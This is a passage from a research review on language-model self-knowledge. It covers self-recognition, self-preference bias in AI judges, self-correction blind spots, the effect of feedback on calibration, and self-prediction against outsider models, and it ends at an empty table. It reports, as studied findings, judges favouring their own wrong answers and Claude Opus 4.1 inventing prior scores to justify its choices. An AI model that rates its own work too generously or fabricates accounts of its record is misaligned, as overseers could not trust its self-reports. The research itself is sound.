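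A model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own writing. Suppose it says "yes" to 30% of its own texts and 12% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.88, or 82.2%, almost exactly the average on the short texts. But its verdicts have an AUROC of 0.59, so it does have some ability to tell its own texts from others. It just says "yes" too often for a test in which "no" is right 90% of the time.

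A second test by Bai and colleagues gives stronger evidence of failure. They gave each model a list of all ten models and asked which had written the text. Accuracy was 10.3% for one set of texts and 10.9% for the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time.

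Some of these failures had little to do with reading the text. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released. In another, it leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. A model may therefore detect familiar features in a text but fail to connect them with its own name.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, it denied writing nearly all of them, including its own. A model choosing between two texts cannot answer "no" to both, so that test can reveal a weak ability that a yes-or-no question hides. The papers also used different texts and models, and neither tested whether a model judges correctness better when it recognises the answer as its own.

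### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Self-preference would matter for self-judgement even if models recognised their own text poorly, since a judge might favour an answer just because it is familiar. The usual test takes questions that a judge got wrong and another model got right, shows the judge both answers, and records how often it votes for its own. A high rate doesn't establish self-preference, because these questions are hard for the judge and it might vote for a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

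Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this by removing the judge's own answer. They replaced it with a different model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the right answer as the alternative, and asked the judge to vote again. For each question, they computed

difference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for substitute wrong answer)

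Each probability is an average over both orders of the answers. If several other models had also failed the question, Roytburg and colleagues averaged the votes for those models' answers. They then took the mean difference over all the questions and tested whether it was above zero.

One judge was Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout, which judged answers to QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. Over 2,146 questions that Scout got wrong, its average probability of voting for its own answer was 35.3%, compared with 28.8% for the substitutes, a mean difference of 6.5 points. Most of Scout's apparent self-preference was therefore a general tendency to accept wrong answers to questions it couldn't answer.

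The table shows this case with four others. The substitute's share is the first figure minus the difference.

| Judge and task | Own wrong answer | Substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

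Gemma-2-9B kept more than half of its measured bias. It was more than twice as likely to vote for its own inferior answer as for another model's inferior answer to the same request. AlpacaEval's requests are open-ended and have no answer key, so "inferior" means that a majority of three other models preferred the alternative. Llama3.3-70B also kept a large bias on questions with definite answers, but that result comes from only 58 questions.

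Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figure of 89.6% in two incompatible ways. They write in the abstract that the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of total self-preference, but in the body that uncertainty in judging explains 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, which leaves about a tenth unexplained.

Their results support the second description. For each combination of judge and dataset, they report the relative drop, which for Scout is (35.3 − 6.5) / 35.3, or 82%. The mean drop is 89.55% over the 50 combinations that exclude the two news-summary datasets. The figure is therefore an average of percentage reductions, in which Gemma's 324 examples count as much as Scout's 2,146. It includes reductions of more than 100%, from judges that preferred the substitute to their own answer. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

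The 90% reduction in self-preference is an average, and 28 of the 54 combinations in the full results still show a significant preference, which is apparently what the abstract means by "51% of examples". Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured preference on each of the mathematics, coding and academic datasets.

A judge might also favour its own wrong answer because it still judges that answer correct, rather than because it recognises or prefers the wording. Roytburg and colleagues tested this on the mathematics, coding and academic questions by using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer. If the answer alone explained the preference, the judge should favour such a substitute as much as its own text. For eight of eleven judges, the average difference was zero or negative. It remained at 13.5 points for Llama3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B,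 so those three apparently responded to something in how their answers were argued. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the check's averages don't match the main results even when all substitutes are included.

The replacement removes the effects of a hard question and a weak judge, because the same judge votes on the same question both times. But it also discards every question that no other model got wrong, which is where a judge's errors are most distinctive. Two answers that both lose to the same alternative may still differ in quality. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1, so GPT-4 may have preferred their summaries to its own because they were better.

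For self-knowledge, the negative differences are at least as interesting as the positive ones. A model with some private sign that it had got a question wrong should trust its own wrong answer less than a stranger's. Qwen2.5-7B did exactly this on QuALITY. But it would also do so if it disliked its own style, or if the substitutes argued their wrong answers more persuasively. To tell these apart, one would need the same replacement on questions the judge got right:

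evidence of self-knowledge = difference on right answers − difference on wrong answers

A model that knows when it is right should have a higher difference on its right answers than on its wrong ones. A general liking or dislike of its own text adds the same amount to both differences, so it cancels when they are compared. Roytburg and colleagues restrict their significance tests to wrong answers, because that is where self-preference does harm.

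### Rewording the answer

Editing an answer is another way to remove cues to authorship. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) edited answers to the QuALITY questions, and Roytburg and colleagues later reran their comparison. The lighter edit replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then voted less often for their own wrong answers. Because an edit can also make an answer worse, Mahbub and Feng also edited answers from another model. The votes changed much less, which suggests that the judges had been responding to details of their own wording.

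In the heavier edit, Mahbub and Feng asked the judge to paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. This should have removed self-preference if style were its source, but self-preference increased. They attribute the increase to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once the styles match, which is its own incorrect answer on questions it got wrong.

Paraphrasing an answer removes cues to who wrote it, but it can also remove cues to whether the answer is correct. A paraphrase may drop an "I believe" that signaled doubt, or tidy up a muddled argument that would have revealed a mistake. If the judge writes the paraphrase, the other model's text also becomes more familiar to it. A change in votes after a paraphrase could therefore come from a change in authorship cues, correctness cues, or familiarity. Replacing two words with synonyms, by contrast,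 leaves most of the answer's content and tone unchanged.

The matched replacement also changes how one should read the synonym test. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the matched replacement to QuALITY, Scout was the only one of three judges that still favoured its own wrong answers. Llama3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time and for the substitutes 41.1% of the time. A judge like this may reject its own wrong answers more often after an edit, but not because the edit removed excess self-preference, since the judge had none.

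### Changing who appears to have written the answer

Experimenters can also keep the text the same and change only its stated author. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each of two summaries with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the other model had written it. Llama 2 showed no clear effect, and neither did any model on the other dataset. Since only the labels changed, any shift in preference came from what the judge had been told about authorship.

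Asking a model explicitly about itself can also distort its predictions. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in harmful ways, and asked the same about AI agents in general. The models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower, and no more accurate. A judge that knows an answer is its own might be too generous for the same reason, although the study asked about conduct, not the correctness of answers.

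Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, if the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3", a model typically points out the mistake. If "The answer is 3" stands at the start of the model's own reply, the model may simply stop there. Tsui tested 14 open models on errors that ranged from trivial slips like this one to flawed steps in long mathematical solutions, and defined

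blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after an error in the user's message and 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%.

This comparison keeps the question, the error and the model's knowledge the same, so a model that corrects the user can clearly spot the mistake. But Tsui inserted most of these errors, and an inserted error would lack any private trace that a model's own failed recall might leave. The two conditions also differ in more than apparent authorship, since the model is starting a reply to somebody in one and continuing a text that may already look finished in the other. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the roles in a conversation rather than authorship.

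Other results suggest that the models mostly failed to start checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training datasets. The typical example had none in datasets for ordinary chat models, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Models trained on few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake may not have learned to do it.

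Tsui ran a smaller test with real errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. By this measure, presenting an answer as someone else's helps a model catch only a small share of the errors it misses. Most of the remaining errors may come from missing knowledge, or from false beliefs that the model holds no matter who states them.

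The blind spot probably doesn't explain why models judged their own answers poorly in the grids from Xiao and colleagues. Their prompts refer to the target in the third person, so a model judging itself already reads its answer as it would another model's and doesn't have to interrupt its own reply to object.

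## What labelled right and wrong answers teach a judge

The trained judges in the grids from Xiao and colleagues each learned from nearly 10,000 answers marked right or wrong. Other researchers put a few marked answers in the prompt, or tell a model whether its last answer was right. A model may judge itself better after such feedback without having learned anything about itself, because the feedback also carries other kinds of information, most of which an outsider could use.

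Researchers also use "accuracy" for two things that feedback can improve. Answering accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, and judging accuracy is the share of answers it judges correctly. Suppose a model gets 60% of quiz questions right and accepts all its own answers, so its judging accuracy is also 60%. If it then learns some history from a labelled record and gets 70% right, its judging accuracy rises to 70% too, although it still accepts every answer. An experimenter who wants to measure judging therefore has to keep the answers fixed while the judge learns.

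### Fifteen marked answers

Suppose that the small model from the Monroe example reads fifteen of its past quiz answers, each marked right or wrong, before it judges its next one. The record could help in several ways that don't require self-knowledge:

- It can supply facts. An entry that marks "Thomas Jefferson" right for the president who followed John Adams helps the judge reject Monroe as the third president.
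- It can show what kind of reply the experimenter expects, such as a bare "yes" or "no".
- It gives the model's overall success rate.
- It can reveal hard topics, for example if most of the wrong answers concern early presidents.
- It can reveal cues in the wording, for example if "I believe" appears mostly in wrong answers.
- It can put pressure on the model to comply. After a long run of answers marked wrong, a modest reply may seem called for, whether or not the next answer is doubtful.

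Learning only the success rate can greatly improve a judge's calibration. A model that is right 80% of the time but always states a confidence of 97% has a calibration error of 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17. If it then sees a record in which 12 of 15 answers are right, and says 80% every time from then on, its calibration error falls to zero. But its judging accuracy stays at 80%, because both 97% and 80% count as "yes", and its AUROC stays at 0.5, because all its confidences still tie. It is still a flat judge, like the one that gave all ten invented answers a confidence of 0.60.

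The success rate in that record also happened to be closer than usual to the model's true rate. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the success rate in fifteen answers differs from the true rate by 8 percentage points on average, so the calibration error would more typically fall to about 0.08.

In early work, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that putting more marked examples before a P(True) question, up to 20, mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC.

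### Records that help an outsider

A record of marked answers can do more than set the judge's level of confidence if it includes answers similar to the one being judged. For each new answer, Xiao and colleagues added the five most similar of the target's marked answers to the judge's prompt. The judge could reason in writing before stating a percentage. The table gives each score without the five examples and then with them.

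| Judge | Target | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B | 0.807 → 0.833 | 0.166 → 0.119 | 0.725 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.780 → 0.811 | 0.161 → 0.103 | 0.833 → 0.862 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-27B | 0.797 → 0.798 | 0.160 → 0.155 | 0.738 → 0.726 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.764 → 0.743 | 0.160 → 0.166 | 0.805 → 0.785 |

The larger judge's AUROC rose by 0.071 on Gemma's answers, and knowing a success rate alone could not have produced that gain. None of the gain comes from self-knowledge, because Qwen was judging another company's model. The five examples may have supplied relevant facts or shown which topics Gemma gets wrong. The smaller judge did not improve, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to use such examples.

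Xiao and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models together, and compared it with copies that had each trained on a single target's marked answers. The copy trained on all eight did better on every target, by an average of 2.22 percentage points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC. One of the targets was Qwen3-8B itself. Adding the other seven models' marked answers to Qwen3-8B's own raised the judge's AUROC on Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.835 to 0.867.

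The eight-record judge had seen eight times as many marked answers as any of the others, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. Extra data is less able to explain its results on unfamiliar targets. It had never seen an answer from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, yet it judged that model's answers with an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a judge trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. On the stronger Qwen3-32B, also new to it, the two kinds of judge scored almost the same, at 0.877 and 0.876. Most of what a judge learns from marked answers is apparently useful for any target.

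The eight-record judge's ability to rank answers carried over to new questions, but its calibration carried over less well. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a judge trained on TriviaQA did, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its calibration error was 0.105, against 0.023 for the other judge. Xiao and colleagues then used 5% of the labelled TriviaQA answers to adjust its confidences, which cut the error to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

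### Predicting success on whole kinds of task

A model can accurately predict its overall success rate and still fail to predict where it is weak. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tests the two abilities separately. In the study, 27 open and 6 commercial vision-language models, which take images as well as text, first predicted their success rates on various kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. The prompt gave a short definition and two examples of each kind. The models then answered 12,855 questions about images. The main results cover 11 kinds of task and the 26 open models that followed the reply format.

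The open models predicted that they would get 84% right on average, but they got 72%. When two tasks were compared, their predictions identified the harder one only 52% of the time, with more weight given to pairs that differed more in difficulty. The average accuracy of the other models identified the harder task 94% of the time. Even a model that predicted its overall accuracy well could be badly wrong about its weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and got 87%, but it expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where it got 94%.

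To separate what is particular to each model from shared difficulty, Kim and Moon fitted two straight lines across the 11 kinds of task:

model's accuracy = a + b × (other models' average accuracy) + remainder 1

model's prediction = c + d × (other models' average accuracy) + remainder 2

Remainder 1 is positive on tasks where the model does better than the other models' results suggest, and remainder 2 is positive where it predicts that it will. The correlation between the two remainders, called a partial correlation, measures how well the model predicts its particular strengths and weaknesses. A model scores zero if it predicts the same figure for every task, or if its predictions reflect only which tasks are hard for every model.

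The table shows results for GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on three of the eleven tasks. All figures are in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy | Other models | Remainder 1 | Prediction | Remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 81 | 72 | +6 | 98 | +13 |
| Finding small details | 76 | 66 | +8 | 82 | −4 |
| Mathematics with figures | 52 | 57 | −5 | 82 | −6 |

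The model correctly identifies reading text as a relative strength and mathematics as a relative weakness, but it doesn't identify finding small details as its greatest relative strength. Across all 11 tasks, its partial correlation is +0.33.

Subtracting the other models' average from both a model's accuracy and its predictions makes the two differences correlate even if the predictions carry no information about accuracy, because the same average appears in both. Kim and Moon found that a model predicting the same figure for every task could reach a correlation as high as +0.34 this way.

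The open models' partial correlations averaged +0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.28). As a check, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with the ones the other models had made about themselves, and the average fell to −0.01. The interval for the difference barely includes zero, which would hint at self-knowledge, but the average for the models' own predictions dropped to between 0.02 and 0.05 when the prompt contained different example questions.

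The models did have particular weaknesses to know about. Differences specific to a model on a task made up 20% of the variation in accuracy, and sampling error could explain only a small part of that. In Blandfort and Pawar's study that share was about 4%, so we can learn little from its failure to find self-knowledge of capability, and more from the failure here.

### The same record with and without marks

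Kim and Moon then gave each model a record of its earlier answers to 2, 5 or 15 questions of the same kind. One version of the record marked each answer and corrected the wrong ones. Another left out the marks, and a third gave only a line such as "12 of 15 correct". The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap if one simply predicts the success rate in the record.

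| Questions in record | Marked answers | Unmarked answers | Count only | Success rate in record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 8.7 |

Without any record, the gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 22.0 points. Fifteen marked answers cut it by 9.7 points and fifteen unmarked ones by 3.2, so most of the gain came from the marks. Giving the models only the number of right answers worked as well as giving them the full marked record, which suggests that they learned little else from the marked answers. They also didn't use that number fully, since copying it would have left a gap of 8.7 points, close to the 8 or so expected from chance with fifteen answers. When a model given only the number departed from it, its prediction was too high 89% of the time.

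The other models' results were again the better predictor. When Kim and Moon combined the success rate from a two-question record with the other models' average accuracy on the task, the gap was only 7.5 points. Nearly all of that precision must come from the other models' results, since two answers provide very little information.

Kim and Moon also showed each model another model's record and told it the record was its own. For every 10 points by which the two records' success rates differed, the prediction moved 5.4 points towards the false record, and the shift was in that direction for all 26 models. A model with firm knowledge of its own ability should have resisted the false record, but these models based their predictions mostly on whatever record they saw.

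### Training on one's own successes or someone else's

A record about counting can't show whether a model would recognise a weakness in a task it has not tried. Kim and Moon therefore trained three models to state their own accuracy on some kinds of task and tested them on others. They also trained copies of the three to state the accuracy of a different model, chosen because it was about as good overall but had different strengths and weaknesses. The table gives results on kinds of task not used in training. The third column is the average predicted accuracy minus the actual accuracy, in percentage points. The fourth is how often the model, given a pair of tasks, picked the one it was better at.

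| Model | Trained on the accuracy of | Overestimate | Correct picks | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | no training | +15.6 | 48% | +0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | itself | +2.3 | 53% | −0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −7.5 | 61% | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | no training | +12.8 | 57% | +0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | itself | −0.9 | 48% | −0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −9.1 | 63% | −0.11 |
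| GLM-4.6V-Flash | no training | +14.8 | 50% | −0.01 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | itself | +0.2 | 68% | +0.36 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | +7.6 | 52% | +0.40 |

After training on its own successes, each model could estimate its overall accuracy roughly correctly, even on unfamiliar tasks. Training on another model's successes instead moved its estimate towards that model's accuracy. Neither kind of training taught the models which of two tasks they were better at, but choosing the task with the higher average accuracy among the other models was right for 94–96% of the same pairs.

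GLM-4.6V-Flash's partial correlation rose from about zero to +0.36 after training on its own record. It rose to +0.40 in a copy trained on the record of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a model that tends to be strong where GLM is weak. The copy's gain can't have come from information about GLM in the labels, so the first gain isn't good evidence of growing self-knowledge. With three models and wide intervals, the experiment can't exclude a moderate benefit from training on a model's own record. For GLM, the interval for the difference between the two kinds of training runs from −0.44 to +0.39.

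The training was still useful. Kim and Moon had the models hand the tasks they expected to do worst on to a stronger system, and scored the order of the handoffs from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). Training on their own accuracy raised the three models' average score from 0.10 to 0.59, and training on another model's accuracy raised it to 0.49. Ordering the tasks by other models' average accuracy scored about 0.84.

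### A signal that appears during answering

Kim and Moon did find information about each model's particular weaknesses in the probabilities it gave its own answers. They had each model answer five questions of each kind, without marking the answers, and averaged those probabilities. The partial correlation between this average and the model's accuracy was +0.26 (95% interval +0.18 to +0.34), and it was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. When they used other models' probabilities on the same questions instead, the partial correlation was −0.01. A similar signal tracked how much each model's accuracy fell on lower-resolution images.

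Asking models for the information in words worked less well. The confidence they stated right after each answer gave only +0.13. GPT-6 Luna's answer probabilities gave +0.46 with five questions per task, but the predictions it had stated beforehand gave −0.03.

The signal is specific to the model but may not be privileged, because an outsider might learn as much by reading the five answers. In a similar test, Kim and Moon trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after reading five of its own unmarked answers, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from Qwen3.5-9B's answers. On degraded images, Qwen3.5-9B's statements followed its particular weaknesses more closely than when it was trained on other models' accuracy. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well, and neither model picked up the signal across kinds of task.

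### When the only label is "right" or "wrong"

In the Delegate Game, devised by Ackerman (2025) in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model must answer each question or pass it to a teammate, so that the team gets as many right as possible. The example prompt lists 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers, unmarked, and shows whether the teammate got each one right. The model can therefore learn from the marks how good the teammate is, but it must use its own confidence to decide when it needs help.

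Ackerman tested models from 2024 and 2025 and compared their decisions with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test. After controlling for features such as length, topic and human ratings of difficulty, the correlation was at most about 0.3 for every model on each of four question sets. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above the better player's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

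The result is evidence that models act on information about their likely success, but the controls don't fully remove shared difficulty. Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for language models, so another model's success on each question would make a stronger control. Some models also relied on misleading cues. For example, they delegated factual questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. When allowed to explain its choices, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented marks it hadn't been given. Before one decision to delegate, it claimed to have got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right, but before decisions to answer, it claimed 32.

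Ackerman's Second Chance Game gives the model a label about itself, which may be false. The model sees a question from the earlier test, learns that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it chose before. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that. Since any new prompt can change an answer, Ackerman compared this with a neutral message saying that the response had got lost:

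score = (changes after "wrong" − changes after "lost") / (1 − changes after "lost")

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after "wrong", it scores 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38. Many recent models scored above zero, but the best made only about half the changes they should have.

Ackerman ruled out other explanations for changed answers, including random guesses, implausible picks and added randomness, for three OpenAI models on both question sets. In an earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, GPT-4o's new answer was its former second choice in 73.1% of changes on factual questions. Picking at random among the three remaining options would give 33%.

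A model could still get these results without predicting its own answer. Being told "Your answer was incorrect" suggests that the most obvious option is wrong, because most models would have chosen it, so the model could move to the next most plausible option. One could test this by telling the model that a different model had got the question wrong. If it changed its answers just as often, its success in the game would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

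False labels can also make a model give up right answers. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the product of a chemical reaction. It learned first from a stronger model's explanations, then from its own correct answers, and finally from pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. Its answering accuracy rose from 31.0% after the first stage to 42.8% after the last. Much of that improvement came from more consistently giving answers it could already reach. A vote over nine attempts by the first-stage model matched or beat a single attempt by the final model in 8 of 10 reaction classes.

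The researchers then told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third. As a share of the model's accuracy after a neutral review, the loss rose from 13% at the first stage to 22% at the third, so the larger drop wasn't only because the model had more right answers to lose. Telling it that it was right raised accuracy by less than a point. These are net figures, so if the model also corrected some mistakes, it abandoned more right answers than they suggest. Training on marked answers had made the model more accurate but also easier to talk out of a correct answer.

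Repeated, truthful feedback can also separate answering from judging. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models read or complete pairs of words. Later in the same conversation, each model judged whether it or the user had supplied the second word of each pair, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. In some runs, the researchers told the model in the next message whether its last response was right.

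Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the user's words and 38.5% of their own. With feedback, both figures were close to 57%. The average hardly changed, so on the whole feedback removed a bias towards attributing words to the user but did not make the judgements more accurate. Results varied a good deal between models, and Gemma3-12B began to systematically attribute the user's words to itself and its own words to the user.

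Feedback also lowered the models' confidence, but not because they had learned which judgements to doubt. Without feedback, they gave right judgements 0.06 points more confidence than wrong ones on the six-point scale, and with feedback they gave them 0.06 points less. Llama 3.3 70B became better at telling the sources apart in the shorter of the two tests, yet the AUROC of its confidence was 0.34, which means it tended to be more confident in its wrong judgements than in its right ones. Its answers alone would have suggested that feedback had improved its knowledge of what it had said.

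### Controls that make a gain informative

Suppose fifteen marked answers raise the small model's AUROC on its own quiz answers from 0.60 to 0.70. Five more runs would help explain the gain.

| Change to the record | If the gain remains | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the marks | The questions, answers or reply format were enough | The marks mattered |
| Give only the success rate | The model needed to know only its overall level | The individual entries mattered |
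| Shuffle the marks among the answers | Format, success rate or pressure to comply produced it | The model used which answers were right |
| Use another model's marked answers | The record taught general facts or shared difficulty | The target's own record mattered |
| Test on topics outside the record | The model learned more than facts about those topics | The benefit was confined to the topics in the record |

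The success rate could easily explain better calibration but is less likely to explain better AUROC. Shuffling the labels can mark a correct answer such as "Thomas Jefferson" wrong and teach the judge something false. A drop below 0.60 would therefore show that the model had relied on the false labels, not that it had lost a private signal. Another model's record should have about the same success rate as the target's, or a difference in success rate could be mistaken for a difference in knowledge.

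Even a gain that depends on the target's own, correctly matched marks and extends to new topics need not come from self-knowledge, because an outside judge might gain as much from the same marked answers. If an outsider also rose from 0.60 to 0.70, both judges would have learned equally well from those answers. If the outsider reached only 0.65, the small model's extra 0.05 would be worth investigating, provided that the two judges gained equally from a third model's marked answers.

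## Tests of self-prediction against an equally informed outsider

An outsider can also learn from records other than marked answers. Researchers have trained a second model on a record of the target's behaviour, then tested whether the target still predicts its own behaviour better. If it does, the record can't explain the advantage, because both models were trained on it.

The predicted behaviour can be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Suppose an experimenter asks the small model from the Monroe example to predict the second character of the answer it would give if asked to name the third president. It would answer "James Monroe", so the correct prediction is "a". A larger model that knows the third president was Thomas Jefferson might predict "h", unless it had learned from the record that the small model mixes up early presidents.

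### What the comparison assumes

The comparison assumes that the target and the outsider receive the same evidence about the target and learn equally well from it.

The first premise fails if the target's original training included descriptions of its own habits that the outsider never read. *Looking Inward*, the 2024 paper that introduced this test for a wide range of behaviours, defines introspection by comparison with an outsider that has all of the target's training data. In the experiments, the outsiders received only examples of the target's behaviour, which the researchers assumed would be about as useful as the full data. The researchers also tested models before any special training, and most predicted their own behaviour no better than if they had always guessed the most common response. The models could therefore make little use of any descriptions of themselves they had learned,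 though the special training might still have brought some out.

The second premise fails if one model learns better than the other. Training each model to predict both itself and the other helps, because a general lead in learning cancels out when the two models' advantages in predicting themselves are averaged.

Training in both directions can't correct for a difference in fit. The target already computes its own answers, so training only has to teach it to report some property of them. The outsider has to learn to imitate a different model, and the examples may not contain enough information for that. This difference might be the privileged access that researchers are looking for, but another model with nearly the same weights as the target would have most of the same advantage.

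Training the target to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found, so its predictions may describe how it used to behave. *Looking Inward* dealt with this by training the target first, recording how it behaved afterwards, and giving the outsider that record, which if anything favoured the outsider.

### Predicting a short answer

In *Looking Inward*, the models predicted simple properties of their own responses, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, whether they would pick either B or D on a multiple-choice question, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked for a property because a model asked to predict its whole response could simply answer the original question. The researchers also didn't let the models reason in writing first.

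Each model trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets and then predicted the same properties on six other datasets. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

| Target | Llama as predictor | GPT-4o as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did:

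self-advantage = ½ × [(48.5 − 31.8) + (49.4 − 36.6)]

= ½ × (16.7 + 12.8) = +14.75 percentage points

This is a large effect, and a shortage of examples doesn't explain it, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

The self-trained models could also predict how likely various responses were, even though the training examples gave only each model's most likely response. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3. Llama improved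 less on other properties of its responses.

The researchers then took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about its own behaviour. On new prompts where its responses had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour. But the experiment didn't compare the model with an outsider, which might also have shifted its predictions towards the new behaviour if given the same 1,000 responses.

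A natural explanation for all these results is what the researchers call self-simulation. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model would internally produce "Fuji" and then read off "u". This would explain why the predictions follow changes in behaviour and contain information about probabilities, since they come from the same weights as the behaviour.

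It would also explain why models could not do better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. A model can compute one word before replying, but probably not a whole review. Training on the simple properties also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except on one that closely resembled the training.

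The advantage also did not extend to every short question. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction with 74.5% accuracy, no better than GPT-4o, which was trained on Llama's record and reached 76.5%. Both were far above the 50% baseline, so both had learned a lot about Llama from the record.

Whether self-simulation counts as privileged depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. The target has a real advantage over an outsider that has only the record. But an outsider that can run the target can give it the original prompt and read the second character of its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking the target to predict that character. The advantage would therefore disappear under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which allows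 a third party as much computation as the model, even though the paper cites *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access.

### Explaining internal features

A model might also know about the computations behind its answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe features inside a target model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that becomes active for a certain kind of text. A good description of a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names".

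The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed fixed while a copy of it learned to explain its features. The researchers inserted a feature's list of numbers into the explainer's input, where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to write the feature's description. Every explainer received the same features and descriptions, so they all had the same evidence.

The table shows two scores, both out of 100. The first is another language model's rating of how closely the descriptions of 1,550 new features matched reference descriptions. The second measures how well a description of a whole activation, rather than a single feature, lets another model predict where that activation pattern will appear in a text. The similarity column shows how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's on the same text.

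| Explainer | Similarity to target | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
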